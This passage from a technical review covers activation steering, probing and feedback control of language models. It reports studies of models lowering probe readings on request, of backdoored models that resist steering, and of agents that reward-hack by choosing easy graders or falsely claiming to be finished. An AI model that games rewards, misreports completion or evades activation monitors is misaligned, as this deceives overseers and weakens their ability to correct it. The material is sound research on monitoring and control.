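McKenzie and colleagues suggest that resistance could protect a model against an attacker who manipulates its activations. They add that it could also undo steering that a developer applies to make the model safer, since the model can't distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering.

Neither effect is large yet. The strongest model showed no successful restart in more than 96% of steered replies, and in about 85% even with the self-monitoring instruction. Restarts were most common at steering strengths slightly below the calibrated one and became rarer as the text broke down, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the model could use stronger steering.

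The risk to helpful steering is less certain, because the experiments used only irrelevant concepts. A push toward honesty or caution normally leaves the reply on topic, so the model would have less text to correct. A push that makes the model refuse a reasonable request might be easier for it to detect. McKenzie and colleagues list safety-relevant steering as an open question.

### Models that change their own activations

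A restart changes the text, but a model might also change its activations while the text stays the same, which would be harder to detect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a simple test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had to write a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned this into a benchmark in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* and ran it on 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They asked each model to copy a neutral sentence while thinking, or while not thinking, about a concept such as bread. They discarded inaccurate copies and measured the residual stream's projection onto the concept's direction.

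Every model could raise the projection on request, although the two GPT-OSS models barely did. Most could also match the order of four requested intensities and place the concept roughly at the requested part of the sentence. None could confine it to a chosen layer. When told not to think about the concept, most models kept the projection near where it was with no instruction and rarely pushed it much lower. Both instructions name the concept, so the mention alone can't explain the difference in their effects.

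The benchmark combines six measures into a score from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models, scored highest at 0.538, and GPT-OSS 120B scored lowest at 0.059. The top score is better than it looks, because the formula is based on a geometric mean and almost every model is near chance on two measures, suppression below the normal level and layer targeting. A model at chance on both but perfect on the other four would score only 0.59. Kowalski and colleagues caution that newer models, which often scored lower, may control their activations in ways that the benchmark misses.

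A commenter on the benchmark's forum post, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, objected that a model told to avoid bread may still represent "avoid bread" along some other direction. The lower projection would then reflect a different way of storing the instruction, which would be hard to justify calling control of the activations. This objection matters for claims about introspection, but the projection could still mislead anyone who relies on it, because it would be low while the information was still there.

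These tests are easy because they name the concept. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to raise or lower a score computed from their activations and showed them the result after every turn. When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But when it wrote the sentences for other models, their scores moved by similar amounts, so much of the effect came from the choice of words.

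With the sentence fixed, only three of ten models showed any control. The largest gap between scores under the "raise" and "lower" instructions was 1.8 points after 30 turns. A further test on eight models used sentences already flagged by probes for properties such as deception. On average across the probes, no model lowered the scores as instructed.

Any feedback controller that reads activations depends on its reading tracking the behavior it regulates. If a model can lower the reading and still behave the same way, the controller will stop pushing too soon. Kowalski and colleagues found that several kinds of monitor readily detected a concept that a model was told to think about but mostly missed one it was told to suppress. Suppression returned the projection to about its normal level, so there may have been little left to detect. The test also used only harmless concepts and open instructions.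 It still shows that a reading can change in response to a prompt while the visible text stays the same, which is a separate problem from whether a probe measures the right thing.

For the models tested so far, ordinary drift is probably the bigger problem. In experiments by Baldelli and colleagues, the probes' scores for the same sentence shifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. A controller with a fixed setpoint would respond to that shift as if the model's behavior had changed.

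## Whether reading the activations is enough to correct them

A controller that corrects a language model while it runs must start from a measurement, usually a probe's score. The correction works only if the measurements reveal the relevant part of the model's state, the score rises and falls with the behavior, and pushing on the activations can change that behavior. Experiments, most of them from 2026, show that these conditions often don't all hold at once. Many steering methods assume that they do, and push along the direction a good probe has found. That direction may reveal a behavior but fail to change it, a problem called the detection-control gap.

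### What a model's text reveals about its state

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether someone who sees only a model's output can work out its state. They define the state as the last $c$ tokens of text, where $c$ is the context length. At each step, the model appends the token it has just generated and drops the oldest one, so after $c$ steps the state consists entirely of outputs. A reader who has followed them all then knows the state exactly, whatever the weights are. A reader who also has the original prompt knows the state from the start, which makes the model observable.

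The argument holds only if the model feeds back discrete tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that it can fail for models that feed back continuous vectors, because their state may hold information that never appears in the output.

Hidden system prompts also break observability, because different prompts can produce the same output. In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B 100 different one-token system prompts, each followed by the same user prompt, and compared up to 100 tokens of output under greedy decoding. The largest group of system prompts with identical outputs contained about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and about 20% for Llama 2 7B. When the hidden input was an average of ten token vectors instead of a real token, the largest groups contained 70% and 15%, respectively.

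A user can learn more by choosing the right prompt. In GPT-2, an optimized user prompt shrank the largest group of hidden prompts that the user can't tell apart to 1% of 1,000, or about ten. System prompts in real products are much longer than one token and probably leave more traces, so these percentages don't apply to them.

Liu and colleagues also optimized a hidden input that made Llama 2 7B begin its answer exactly as it would have without the input, then send the user to a link. Finding such inputs took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards. A steering vector is much like these hidden inputs. If it is too weak to change any token of a greedily decoded reply, the user cannot notice it, and its effect may appear only later.

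The operator has the weights and the full input, and so can read every activation. But no activation is labeled "sycophantic" or "about to invent a fact", so the operator still has to infer what the model will do, usually using a probe.

### A state that one can see but not move

Even perfect knowledge of the state gives no power to change it. Take a system with two coordinates:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}x_t + \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}u_t, \qquad y_t = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}x_t$$

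The reading $y$ is the sum of the two coordinates. Without a push, the first reading is $x_1 + x_2$ and the next is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, so two readings recover both coordinates:

$$x_2 = 2(y_0 - y_1), \qquad x_1 = 2y_1 - y_0$$

If the readings are 7 and 5, the state started at (3, 4). The controller can still recover the starting state after a push between the readings, because the size of the push is known and can be subtracted.

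The push enters only the first coordinate, which never feeds into the second. After $t$ steps, the second coordinate is $0.5^t$ times its starting value, whatever the controller does. For the rank condition, $b$ and $Ab$ are both (1, 0), so the rank is 1. The observability test has the same form but uses the rows $c$ and $cA$, which are (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) and have rank 2. Only the rank condition depends on where the push enters, and only the observability test depends on how the readings are taken, so neither result implies the other.

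Now suppose that the behavior depends only on the second coordinate and that a controller tries to bring the reading to zero. From (3, 4), a push of −5 does this in one step. The state becomes (−2, 2) and the reading is 0, but the second coordinate is the same as it would have been without the push. Someone who watched only the reading would conclude that the correction had worked.

Pushing a language model's activations along a linear probe's direction always moves the probe's score, so a controller can hit its target score even if the model's behavior stays the same. Similarly, warming a thermostat's thermometer raises the reading without heating the house.

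### A score that tracks the prompt but not the choice

A probe can detect a real property of a prompt that doesn't affect what the model does next. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this with the realization effect, a finding from behavioral economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper and less after a loss they have already settled. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was still open, and computed a difference-in-means direction from 756 pairs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. Projecting activations onto this direction also separated open from settled outcomes on new prompts, including some that another model had written.

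They then tested whether the projection predicted the model's bets, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Across all prompts, bets were about 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in the projection. After they controlled for the topic, the amount at stake and other features of the prompt, this fell to about 5 francs, which is indistinguishable from zero. Within matched pairs, differences in projection were almost uncorrelated with differences in bets (0.072) or in a risk rating (0.001). The projection was therefore nearly useless for predicting the model's choice, even though the probe was right about the prompt.

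Steering along the direction did no better. At all five strengths, the median change in both bets and risk ratings was zero. The mean bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the steering was toward "settled" or toward "open". If steering controlled the bets, reversing its sign should have reversed the effect. In a side test, the model labeled each scenario as settled or open. Steering toward "settled" raised the share of "settled" labels from 14% to 20%, and steering toward "open" lowered it to 12%. The direction therefore influenced how the model described a situation slightly more than what it chose. Kocielnik and colleagues also found this difference for risk-taking.

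Steering may have had no effect because the models' bets did not depend on the framing. The models in the study did not reproduce the human realization effect even without steering. Invalid replies also removed about a quarter of the prompts from the steering comparison.

### Perfect detection of invented entities

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies a behavior that Gemma 2 2B clearly shows. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, the model often invents an answer. The researchers used 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones, and scored their probes by AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen invented entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.000 from layer 5 onward.

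The researchers tested each question with a probe trained on the others. This matters because with 100 questions and 2,304 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any labeling of the data, so a perfect fit alone would mean nothing. With so many dimensions, many different directions can also detect the same thing. The researchers built one direction from the difference in mean activations, and another from the model's output vocabulary by contrasting words that open cautious answers with words that open confident ones. Both separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet they were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.11.

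For control, they built a refusal direction, also from the output vocabulary. It was about 83 degrees from the vocabulary-based detection direction (a cosine of 0.12) and slightly more than 90 degrees from the activation-based one (−0.06). If detection and control used the same direction, the cosine would be close to 1.

Pushing along the activation-based direction made the model refuse less and invent more. A sparse autoencoder feature was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change the number of refusals. The vocabulary-based detection direction partly worked, cutting the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40% without causing refusals on real questions. "Failed control" is too strong a description of that result, though it fits the other two attempts.

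Galeone and colleagues trace the failure to the last layers, where most of the activation copies the entity's name. The part of the activation outside the detection direction was about 12 times as large as the part along it, and removing the part along it did not change the predicted token. But the same imbalance exists for real entities, so it explains why the detection signal has little influence, but not why the model makes errors on invented entities.

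### What the angle can and cannot predict

The comparison with output format seems to suggest that the angle between two directions can show in advance whether a behavior is steerable. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped it in code-block markers. The researchers took the output vector for an opening brace and subtracted the one for the marker. The projection onto this difference showed which format the model would use, and adding the difference at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every reply. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

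Here one direction is used both to read the activations and to correct them, but the cosine is 1 only because the researchers used the same vector for both. A format direction computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to that vector, as with invented entities. The format result is also less surprising than it looks, because the behavior is a choice between two tokens, and the vector almost by definition raises the score of one and lowers the score of the other.

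Across four models, the cosine between the detection and refusal directions was between 0.12 and 0.20, which Galeone and colleagues treat as a stable property of language models. The word lists may account for much of it. The detection direction contrasts five cautious openers with five confident ones, and the refusal direction contrasts four refusing openers with four compliant ones. "I" counts in favor on both lists, "The" counts against on both, and "It" counts in favor on one and against on the other. If the output vectors of all these tokens were orthogonal and equally long, the overlap alone would give a cosine of

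$$\frac{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}-\frac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}}} \approx 0.11$$

Real output vectors aren't exactly orthogonal, but the result is close enough to 0.12 that the small positive value is poor evidence of anything deeper.

The angle also failed as a predictor within the study. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused all questions about invented entities without any steering. Gemma 2 9B had almost the same cosine as the 2B model but resisted steering. Galeone and colleagues conclude that a better test is whether the direction that changes the behavior can also detect it. The format direction detects format with an AUC of about 1, but the refusal direction detects invented entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. This test still requires steering experiments.

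They also tried to repair the gap by rotating the detection direction $d$ toward the refusal direction:

$$d_{\text{rot}} = \cos\theta\; d + \sin\theta\; r_\perp$$

where $r_\perp$ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to $d$. At 15 degrees, the result is still 97% aligned with the detection direction. On a harder set of questions, it raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Only one of 55 real questions became a false alarm.

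That is a useful improvement, but the rotation may have contributed little to it. The test on the harder set compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier comparison of angles on 20 invented entities, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the direction rotated by 15 degrees, a difference of one question.

### Wrong answers and hidden triggers

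In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. For each model, they computed a direction that separates right from wrong answers and added it once, at one layer, just before the answer began. They tried six strengths per model, and steering corrected 0% of the wrong answers in all 42 settings.

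Detection was also poor, which weakens this as evidence for a gap. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five larger models the model's own confidence in its output was a better guide than the probes. The intervention was also mild, a single push at one token. And if a model doesn't know who won a certain race, a vector that stands for "correct" can't supply the answer, however good the probe is.

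Roy and colleagues report exactly zero corrections, even when they sampled answers at random, which is suspicious. The accuracies imply about 2,400 wrong answers across the seven models, and random sampling should have turned some of them into right ones by luck, with or without steering. The result may therefore reflect a measurement problem as well as weak steering.

Backdoors are a harder test with higher stakes. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger in its input sets off some hidden behavior. In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when such models were about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the six questions behind those probes and tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The direction worked no better than random ones. No single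 push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

A direction built from the trigger worked better, so at least some of these backdoors respond to steering. But someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger, so they can't build that direction. The comparison with random directions matters because steering strongly in any direction can disrupt a backdoor by damaging the model overall.

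Steering can also fail where a probe still works. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, by Liu and Sreedhar, used 470 test items on cognitive biases such as neglecting base rates. A probe direction that controlled these biases in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not give comparable control in a sibling model trained to imitate another model's reasoning, even though a linear probe could still detect the distinction. The study kept the steering strength fixed, so stronger steering might recover part of the effect. Still, the result is a reason to retest steering vectors after retraining a model rather than rely on the probe's accuracy.

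### Different layers and different coordinates

Part of the gap may come from steering at the wrong layer. Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared that layer with the one where steering works best, using three models that take text, sound and images as input. They steered the models toward emotions such as joy and had a separate classifier rate the replies.

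| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In the Qwen model, a push toward joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. The same push at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and pushes at four layers together raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues emphasize the 26-fold difference between 0.02 and 0.55, which compares one layer with four. Between the two single layers, the difference is about sevenfold.

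Steering fails at layer 27 because it is the last layer. No later layer can build on a change made there, and the change doesn't enter the KV cache, so it can affect future tokens only by altering which token the model picks now. Wang and colleagues also found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23, which suggests that the next token is largely determined by layer 27.

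They propose a formula for the best layer $L$ to steer:

$$\text{effect}(L) \propto \max(0,\, p(L) - \theta)\times\max(0,\, L_{\max} - L - \tau)$$

Here $p(L)$ is the probe's accuracy and $L_{\max}$ is the last layer. The concept must already be readable at the chosen layer, and enough layers must remain after it for steering to take effect. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is thin. With $\theta$ and $\tau$ fitted separately for each model, the formula found the right layer for Qwen but missed by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM. Steering MiniCPM toward joy at four layers had no clear effect, so the layer identified as best for steering it may partly reflect noise.

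Reading and writing may also depend on different coordinates within a layer. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) used only the sign of each activation coordinate. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or professions, they found the coordinates whose signs distinguished the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. Counting matching signs detected the concepts with an average AUC above 0.99. For writing, they took target signs from the output vectors of the concept's words. A coordinate's importance for reading was almost uncorrelated with its importance for writing, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11.

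The two sets also had different effects. Flipping the reading signs lowered the scores of the concept's words, but forcing the signs to their expected values did not raise those scores. A controller built on the reading coordinates could therefore suppress a concept but not induce it. Adding the writing pattern in the middle of the model produced fluent text on the chosen concept 60% to 77% of the time.

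Low overlap alone is weak evidence, though, because the reading set came from activations and the writing set from output weights. In the format experiment, two directions built in these different ways were also nearly at right angles, even though one of them gave complete control. The difference in effects is stronger evidence than the correlation.

### When detection and control coincide

A direction that can be used to read a behavior from the activations often fails to correct it, but not always. Refusal is the best-known case where the same direction does both. Galeone and colleagues describe earlier work in which Arditi and colleagues took the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and found that deleting it from the activations removed refusals in 13 models. Li and colleagues used probe directions to improve truthfulness with Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method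 that Roy and colleagues cite as the reason to expect steering to correct false answers. In *Predictable Steering*, a measure of how well activations separate identified the best layer to steer.

Inference-Time Intervention works inside the attention layers, and some researchers think that choosing more precisely where to intervene could close more of the gap. Each attention layer has many separate units called heads, and the model adds their outputs together in the residual stream. Two heads might carry different signals that are hard to separate after this addition.

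*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) gives a case where this might matter. A user told Llama 3 8B Instruct that cats are better than dogs and, in a separate conversation, that dogs are better than cats. The model usually agreed with both claims. Other topics had a right answer, such as the shape of the Earth. Buchan computed a direction from all cases of agreement and disagreement and used it to make the model less agreeable. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, and agreement with correct statements fell by 14%. Both had started above 90%.

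Steering also reduced the model's agreement with correct statements, though much less than it reduced sycophancy. The size of this side effect depended on the prompt. At a lower strength, agreement with correct statements fell by only 3% when the prompt described a casual chat between friends, but from 100% to 70% under a neutral prompt. A sycophancy test that uses only false claims would miss this side effect, because the model already rejects false claims.

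The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied largely different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan takes this to mean that steering can't control the distinction even though it can be read from the activations. That goes a little too far, because the sycophantic cases were about pets and drinks and the factual ones were about science, so the subspaces may differ by topic. The steering direction also wasn't designed to separate the two kinds of agreement. The natural next test would be to steer with a direction computed from the difference between them.

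Buchan offers two explanations and a test to tell them apart. If summing the heads blurs the distinction, steering individual heads should reduce sycophancy without affecting correct answers. If the difference arises only as the model writes, with early tokens affecting later ones, steering heads at a single layer should fail too. None of these studies includes that experiment. In the two-coordinate example, steering at another site changes $b$, and a push that enters the second coordinate directly would solve the problem there at once.

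### The same score in a different context

Even a probe that detects the right thing and lies along a useful direction needs a threshold, and the right threshold changes with the situation. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Their agents did household tasks in a text-based game that also offered shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to be finished. They finetuned versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of harmless and reward-hacking examples, and computed a reward-hacking score between 0 and 1 from the activations.

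| Reward-hacking share of training data | Average activation score | Steps with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest score rarely took a shortcut, while the one just below it did so constantly. On these averages, an alarm set at 0.9 would go off for the fairly harmless model and stay silent for the worst one. (The shortcut rates look twice too high. They imply 368 shortcuts in 7,322 steps, but Wilhelm and Kao count 184, probably because the table lists each one under two labels. The ranking stays the same.)

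They propose to estimate the risk of the next step from the activation score together with its context:

$$P(\text{risky next step}) = \sigma\!\left(w^\top z + v^\top k + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $z$ holds the internal measurements and $k$ describes the situation, including the previous action, the position in the task and whether a shortcut is available. The internal measurements include entropy, which is high when the model is unsure of its next token.

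Adding context helped the monitor catch bad actions in general, which included invalid and counterproductive moves. When it flagged the riskiest 20% of steps, the activation score alone caught 20% of the bad actions, no better than chance, and the full set of measurements caught 31%. For shortcuts in particular, the activation score alone caught 68% and the full set only 60%. By another metric, which takes more account of false alarms, adding entropy slightly improved detection. Context therefore does not necessarily help, especially with only 184 shortcuts to learn from.

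The formula adds the context to the activation score, so context can shift the threshold but can't change how much a rise in the score matters. If the score predicts shortcuts only when an easy grader is available, the formula would need a term that multiplies the score by the context, or a separate calibration for each context.

Either way, recalibration requires labeled outcomes from the setting where the probe will run, since examples from single replies don't show what a score means for an agent with tools. Recalibration may also have to continue while the model runs, because probe scores can drift within a session, as Baldelli and colleagues found, and because some models can change their own readings when asked.

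## Feedback controllers that act from layer to layer

The smallest feedback law for steering takes one reading and does one subtraction. Let $z$ be the activation at some layer, $v$ a direction of length one, and $\beta^*$ the setpoint, here the projection one wants. The controller reads the current projection and pushes by the difference:

$$u = (\beta^* - v^\top z)\,v$$

With a setpoint of 8, the controller applies a push of 3 to a prompt with a reading of 5 and no push to a prompt already at 8, so both end at 8. A fixed push of 3 also brings the first prompt to 8, but it raises the second to 11. Skifstad and colleagues prove that no push smaller than the controller's reaches the setpoint, because adding anything at right angles to $v$ lengthens the push without changing the reading.

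This corrects the projection at one layer for one token. The next layer then adds its output to the residual stream, which changes the projection again. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighboring layers often partly counteract each other, so the next layer may immediately cancel some of the push. A controller can measure the projection again at every layer, and it can also predict how the remaining layers will change its push.

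Unlike a fixed push, the law gives every prompt the same projection, which erases any differences between prompts that later layers would have used. The projection may also contain more than the intended feature, since the directions for different features are only roughly perpendicular.

### Pushing only past a boundary

LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso's method, replaces the setpoint with a region that a linear probe at each layer marks as acceptable. When an activation lies outside the region, the controller moves it to the nearest point on the boundary.

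For a linear probe, that point has a closed form, so the controller needs no search. Let the probe's raw score be $w^\top z + b$, and let $\tau = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the raw score that corresponds to the lowest acceptable probability, $p$. The push is

$$u = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \tau - w^\top z - b\right)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a raw score of about 1.10. Suppose $w$ has length 2 and a prompt scores −0.50. The shortfall is 1.60, so the push is 0.4 times $w$, which raises the score by 0.4 × 2² = 1.60, to the boundary. A prompt that scores 2 is already past the boundary, so it gets no push.

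A region suits behaviors for which any amount beyond some point is fine, such as a reply that only has to be inoffensive. Someone who wants a moderately formal reply needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a region doesn't suit setting a behavior to a chosen level.

The guarantee, which follows from algebra, is that the score at a layer is inside the region right after the push. It doesn't cover what the next layer does, so the controller has to check again there. It extends to the text only if the probe's score tracks the text's actual attribute. Skifstad and colleagues add that LiSeCo chooses each layer's push without regard to the others. It may therefore make a large push that a later layer would have made unnecessary.

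### The three terms of PID control

PID control is the standard feedback law in industry. It adds up three responses to the error $e$, the setpoint minus the reading. Written for layers instead of continuous time, it is

$$u_k = K_p\,e_k + K_i\sum_{j\le k} e_j + K_d\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the sum of all errors so far, and the derivative term to the latest change in the error. The gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set how strongly each term responds.

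Nguyen and colleagues argue that common steering methods are proportional controllers and share the well-known weakness of such controllers, an error that never goes away. Suppose the projection starts 3 below the setpoint, every layer lowers it by another 1, and the controller corrects half of the error at each layer. The error settles at 2, where the correction of 1 offsets the loss of 1. The table compares this controller with one that adds an integral term with a gain of one quarter.

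| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, proportional only | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.06 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Error, with integral term | 3.00 | 1.75 | 0.69 | −0.02 | −0.36 | −0.45 | −0.38 | −0.25 |

The integral term removes the lasting error because its sum of past errors keeps growing until the push matches the disturbance. It also causes overshoot, since the sum is still large when the error first reaches zero. A derivative term reduces the overshoot by weakening the push while the error is falling fast.

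Nguyen and colleagues found the same three patterns in a randomly initialized 150-layer network and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The error leveled off above zero under proportional control. Adding the integral term brought the error to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

These errors are averages over training prompts, hence the objection that PID steering runs open-loop. The controller responds to errors only while the vectors are being computed, when each layer's vector is calculated with the steering at earlier layers already applied. The vectors are then fixed, so they don't adjust to errors on a new prompt.

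Directional ablation is an exception among the methods that Nguyen and colleagues classify as proportional control. It removes the component of an activation $z$ along a unit vector $r$ by adding $-(r^\top z)\,r$, the smallest feedback law with a setpoint of zero. The direction comes from training data, but the strength depends on the prompt, so the method is closed-loop over layers.

Skifstad and colleagues built the online version needed to meet the objection. Their baseline, Setpoint-PID, applies a PID law to the error it measures in the current forward pass.

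### Planning the pushes backward

PID control corrects errors after they appear. Activation-LQR, the main controller from Skifstad and colleagues, also uses a model of the layers to choose pushes that account for the effects of later layers. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a method from 1960 that minimizes the combined total of squared errors and squared pushes.

Preparation begins with two sets of prompts, such as benign and toxic ones. At each layer $k$, the difference between their mean activations has a unit direction $v_k$ and a size $\mu_k$. The setpoint is $\beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k$, where the user chooses the same $\lambda$ for every layer. Activations differ in size across layers, so multiplying by $\mu_k$ adapts the setpoint to each one.

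Setting $\lambda = 1$ targets the benign average only if toxic prompts project to zero on average. Suppose that toxic prompts project to 4 on average and benign ones to 9. Then $\mu_k$, the difference between the averages, is 5, and $\lambda = 1$ sets the target projection to 5, close to the toxic average. The controller would push a prompt that projects to 7 in the toxic direction. To reach the benign average, the user needs $\lambda = 1.8$.

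Next, the method linearizes each layer around the mean activation of the desired examples, which gives a Jacobian $A_k$, as in the linear model used earlier to work out reachable states. The Riccati recursion then computes the gains, starting at the last layer and working backward. With a single number instead of a whole activation, it reads

$$K_k = \frac{a\,S_{k+1}}{S_{k+1}+r}, \qquad S_k = q + \frac{a^2\,r\,S_{k+1}}{S_{k+1}+r}$$

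Here $a$ is the factor by which the layer multiplies an error, $q$ is the penalty for an error, and $r$ is the penalty for a push. $S_k$ is the total penalty for starting layer $k$ with an error of 1 and pushing optimally from there on.

Let $a$, $q$, $r$ and the final $S$ all equal 1. Counting back from the last layer, the gains are then 0.5, 0.6 and about 0.62. Earlier gains are slightly larger because an early error, if left alone, adds to the penalty at every later layer. The value of $a$ matters more. If the last layer halves the error on its own ($a = 0.5$), its gain falls to 0.25, and if it doubles the error ($a = 2$), its gain rises to 1. A PID controller does not use this information about the layers.

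In the real model, $K_k$ is a matrix as wide and as tall as the activation is long, and the control law is

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k$$

This is the smallest feedback law, except that the push points along $K_k v_k$ instead of $v_k$. The controller takes its reading from the activation that enters the layer and adds the push to the layer's output.

Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once and reuse them for all prompts and tokens, because recomputing the Jacobians for every prompt would be too slow. The controller still counts as feedback because the measured error changes with each activation, even though the gains don't. On one graphics card, Llama 3 8B generated about 34 tokens per second with this controller, compared with 47 without it. Adding a fixed vector instead caused no slowdown.

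Skifstad and colleagues list memory as a limitation because the gain matrices for Llama 3 8B take up about 2 gigabytes. But for a single concept, the control law uses only the product $K_k v_k$, one vector per layer. Storing these 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers instead would take well under a megabyte and replace the matrix multiplications with one dot product and one addition.

### How similar the layers are across prompts

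Reusing the gains makes sense only if a layer's Jacobian stays roughly the same from prompt to prompt. That is a stronger requirement than local linearity, since any smooth layer is nearly linear close to a given activation. A layer with the same Jacobian at every activation would be linear everywhere, apart from a constant.

To test this, Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They kept the few dominant singular directions of each Jacobian and scored the overlap between pairs of Jacobians from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the overlap reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was weaker in the middle. For prompts all about clouds, it was more even across layers, with values near 0.5 in the middle. Three other models showed similar patterns, and mixtures of computer code and Japanese text did too, to a lesser degree.

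These scores are well above those for random matrices, but with a similarity of 0.5, a gain that suits one prompt could easily be wrong for another. The middle layers are also where steering often works best.

The score also ignores a Jacobian's input directions, which are the directions it responds to. It compares only the output directions, where the Jacobian sends the response, and their strengths. If two layers produced the same output direction, one in response to sentiment and the other in response to grammar, they would get a perfect score of 1 even though they would treat a push along the sentiment direction very differently. Comparing $A_k v_k$ across prompts would test this controller more directly, since that vector shows what a layer does to an error along the steered direction.

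### What the tracking bound covers

Skifstad and colleagues derive a limit on how far the projection can end up from its setpoint. Let $\delta_k$ be the distance vector between the current activation and a reference path through the layers, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the error in the projection. Then

$$|\epsilon_k| \le \left|v_k^\top \Phi_{k,1}\,\delta_1\right| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\left\lVert v_k^\top \Phi_{k,i+1}\right\rVert\left(m_i + \frac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2\right)$$

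The matrix $\Phi_{k,i}$ describes how the layers from $i$ up to $k$ change an error when the controller is on. The first term is what remains of the initial error. Each layer in the sum adds a new error with two parts. One part, $m_i$, arises because the reference path is an average of many runs and no single run follows it exactly. The other comes from the layer's curvature $L_i$ and grows with the square of the deviation.

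How large the accumulated error can get depends on whether the controlled layers shrink the errors they receive. If each layer halves the error it receives and adds at most 0.1, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.2. If each layer instead enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the upper bound after 26 layers is about 11.

So the theorem guarantees only a bounded error in one projection, for one token, within one forward pass. The bound also describes a slightly different controller from the one in the experiments. The theorem assumes that the controller responds to the whole deviation $\delta_k$, which gives the controlled layer the matrix $A_k - K_k$. The controller in the experiments responds only to the part along $v_k$, so the layer's matrix is $A_k - K_k v_k v_k^\top$. Errors in other directions go uncorrected until some layer turns them into an error along the measured direction.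 The proof would also work with the second matrix, but the bound could be much larger.

The proof also requires the reference path to have exactly the target projection at every layer. The path is the average of the desired examples, and its projection is $\mu_k$ plus the average projection of the undesired examples. At a given layer, at most one value of $\lambda$ can make the target equal this projection, and that value may not work at the next layer. The experiments use values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2.5.

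In a test on Gemma 2 2B, ten controlled runs stayed within the bound at every layer. $L_i$ was the largest curvature seen in sampled runs, so the test can't rule out prompts that produce higher curvature at some layer. The bound became looser on adversarial prompts, and when the controller tried to make a Japanese prompt follow the path of a prompt about code, but the actual error stayed stable, so the controller may work better in practice than the theory guarantees.

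### Toxicity and truthfulness

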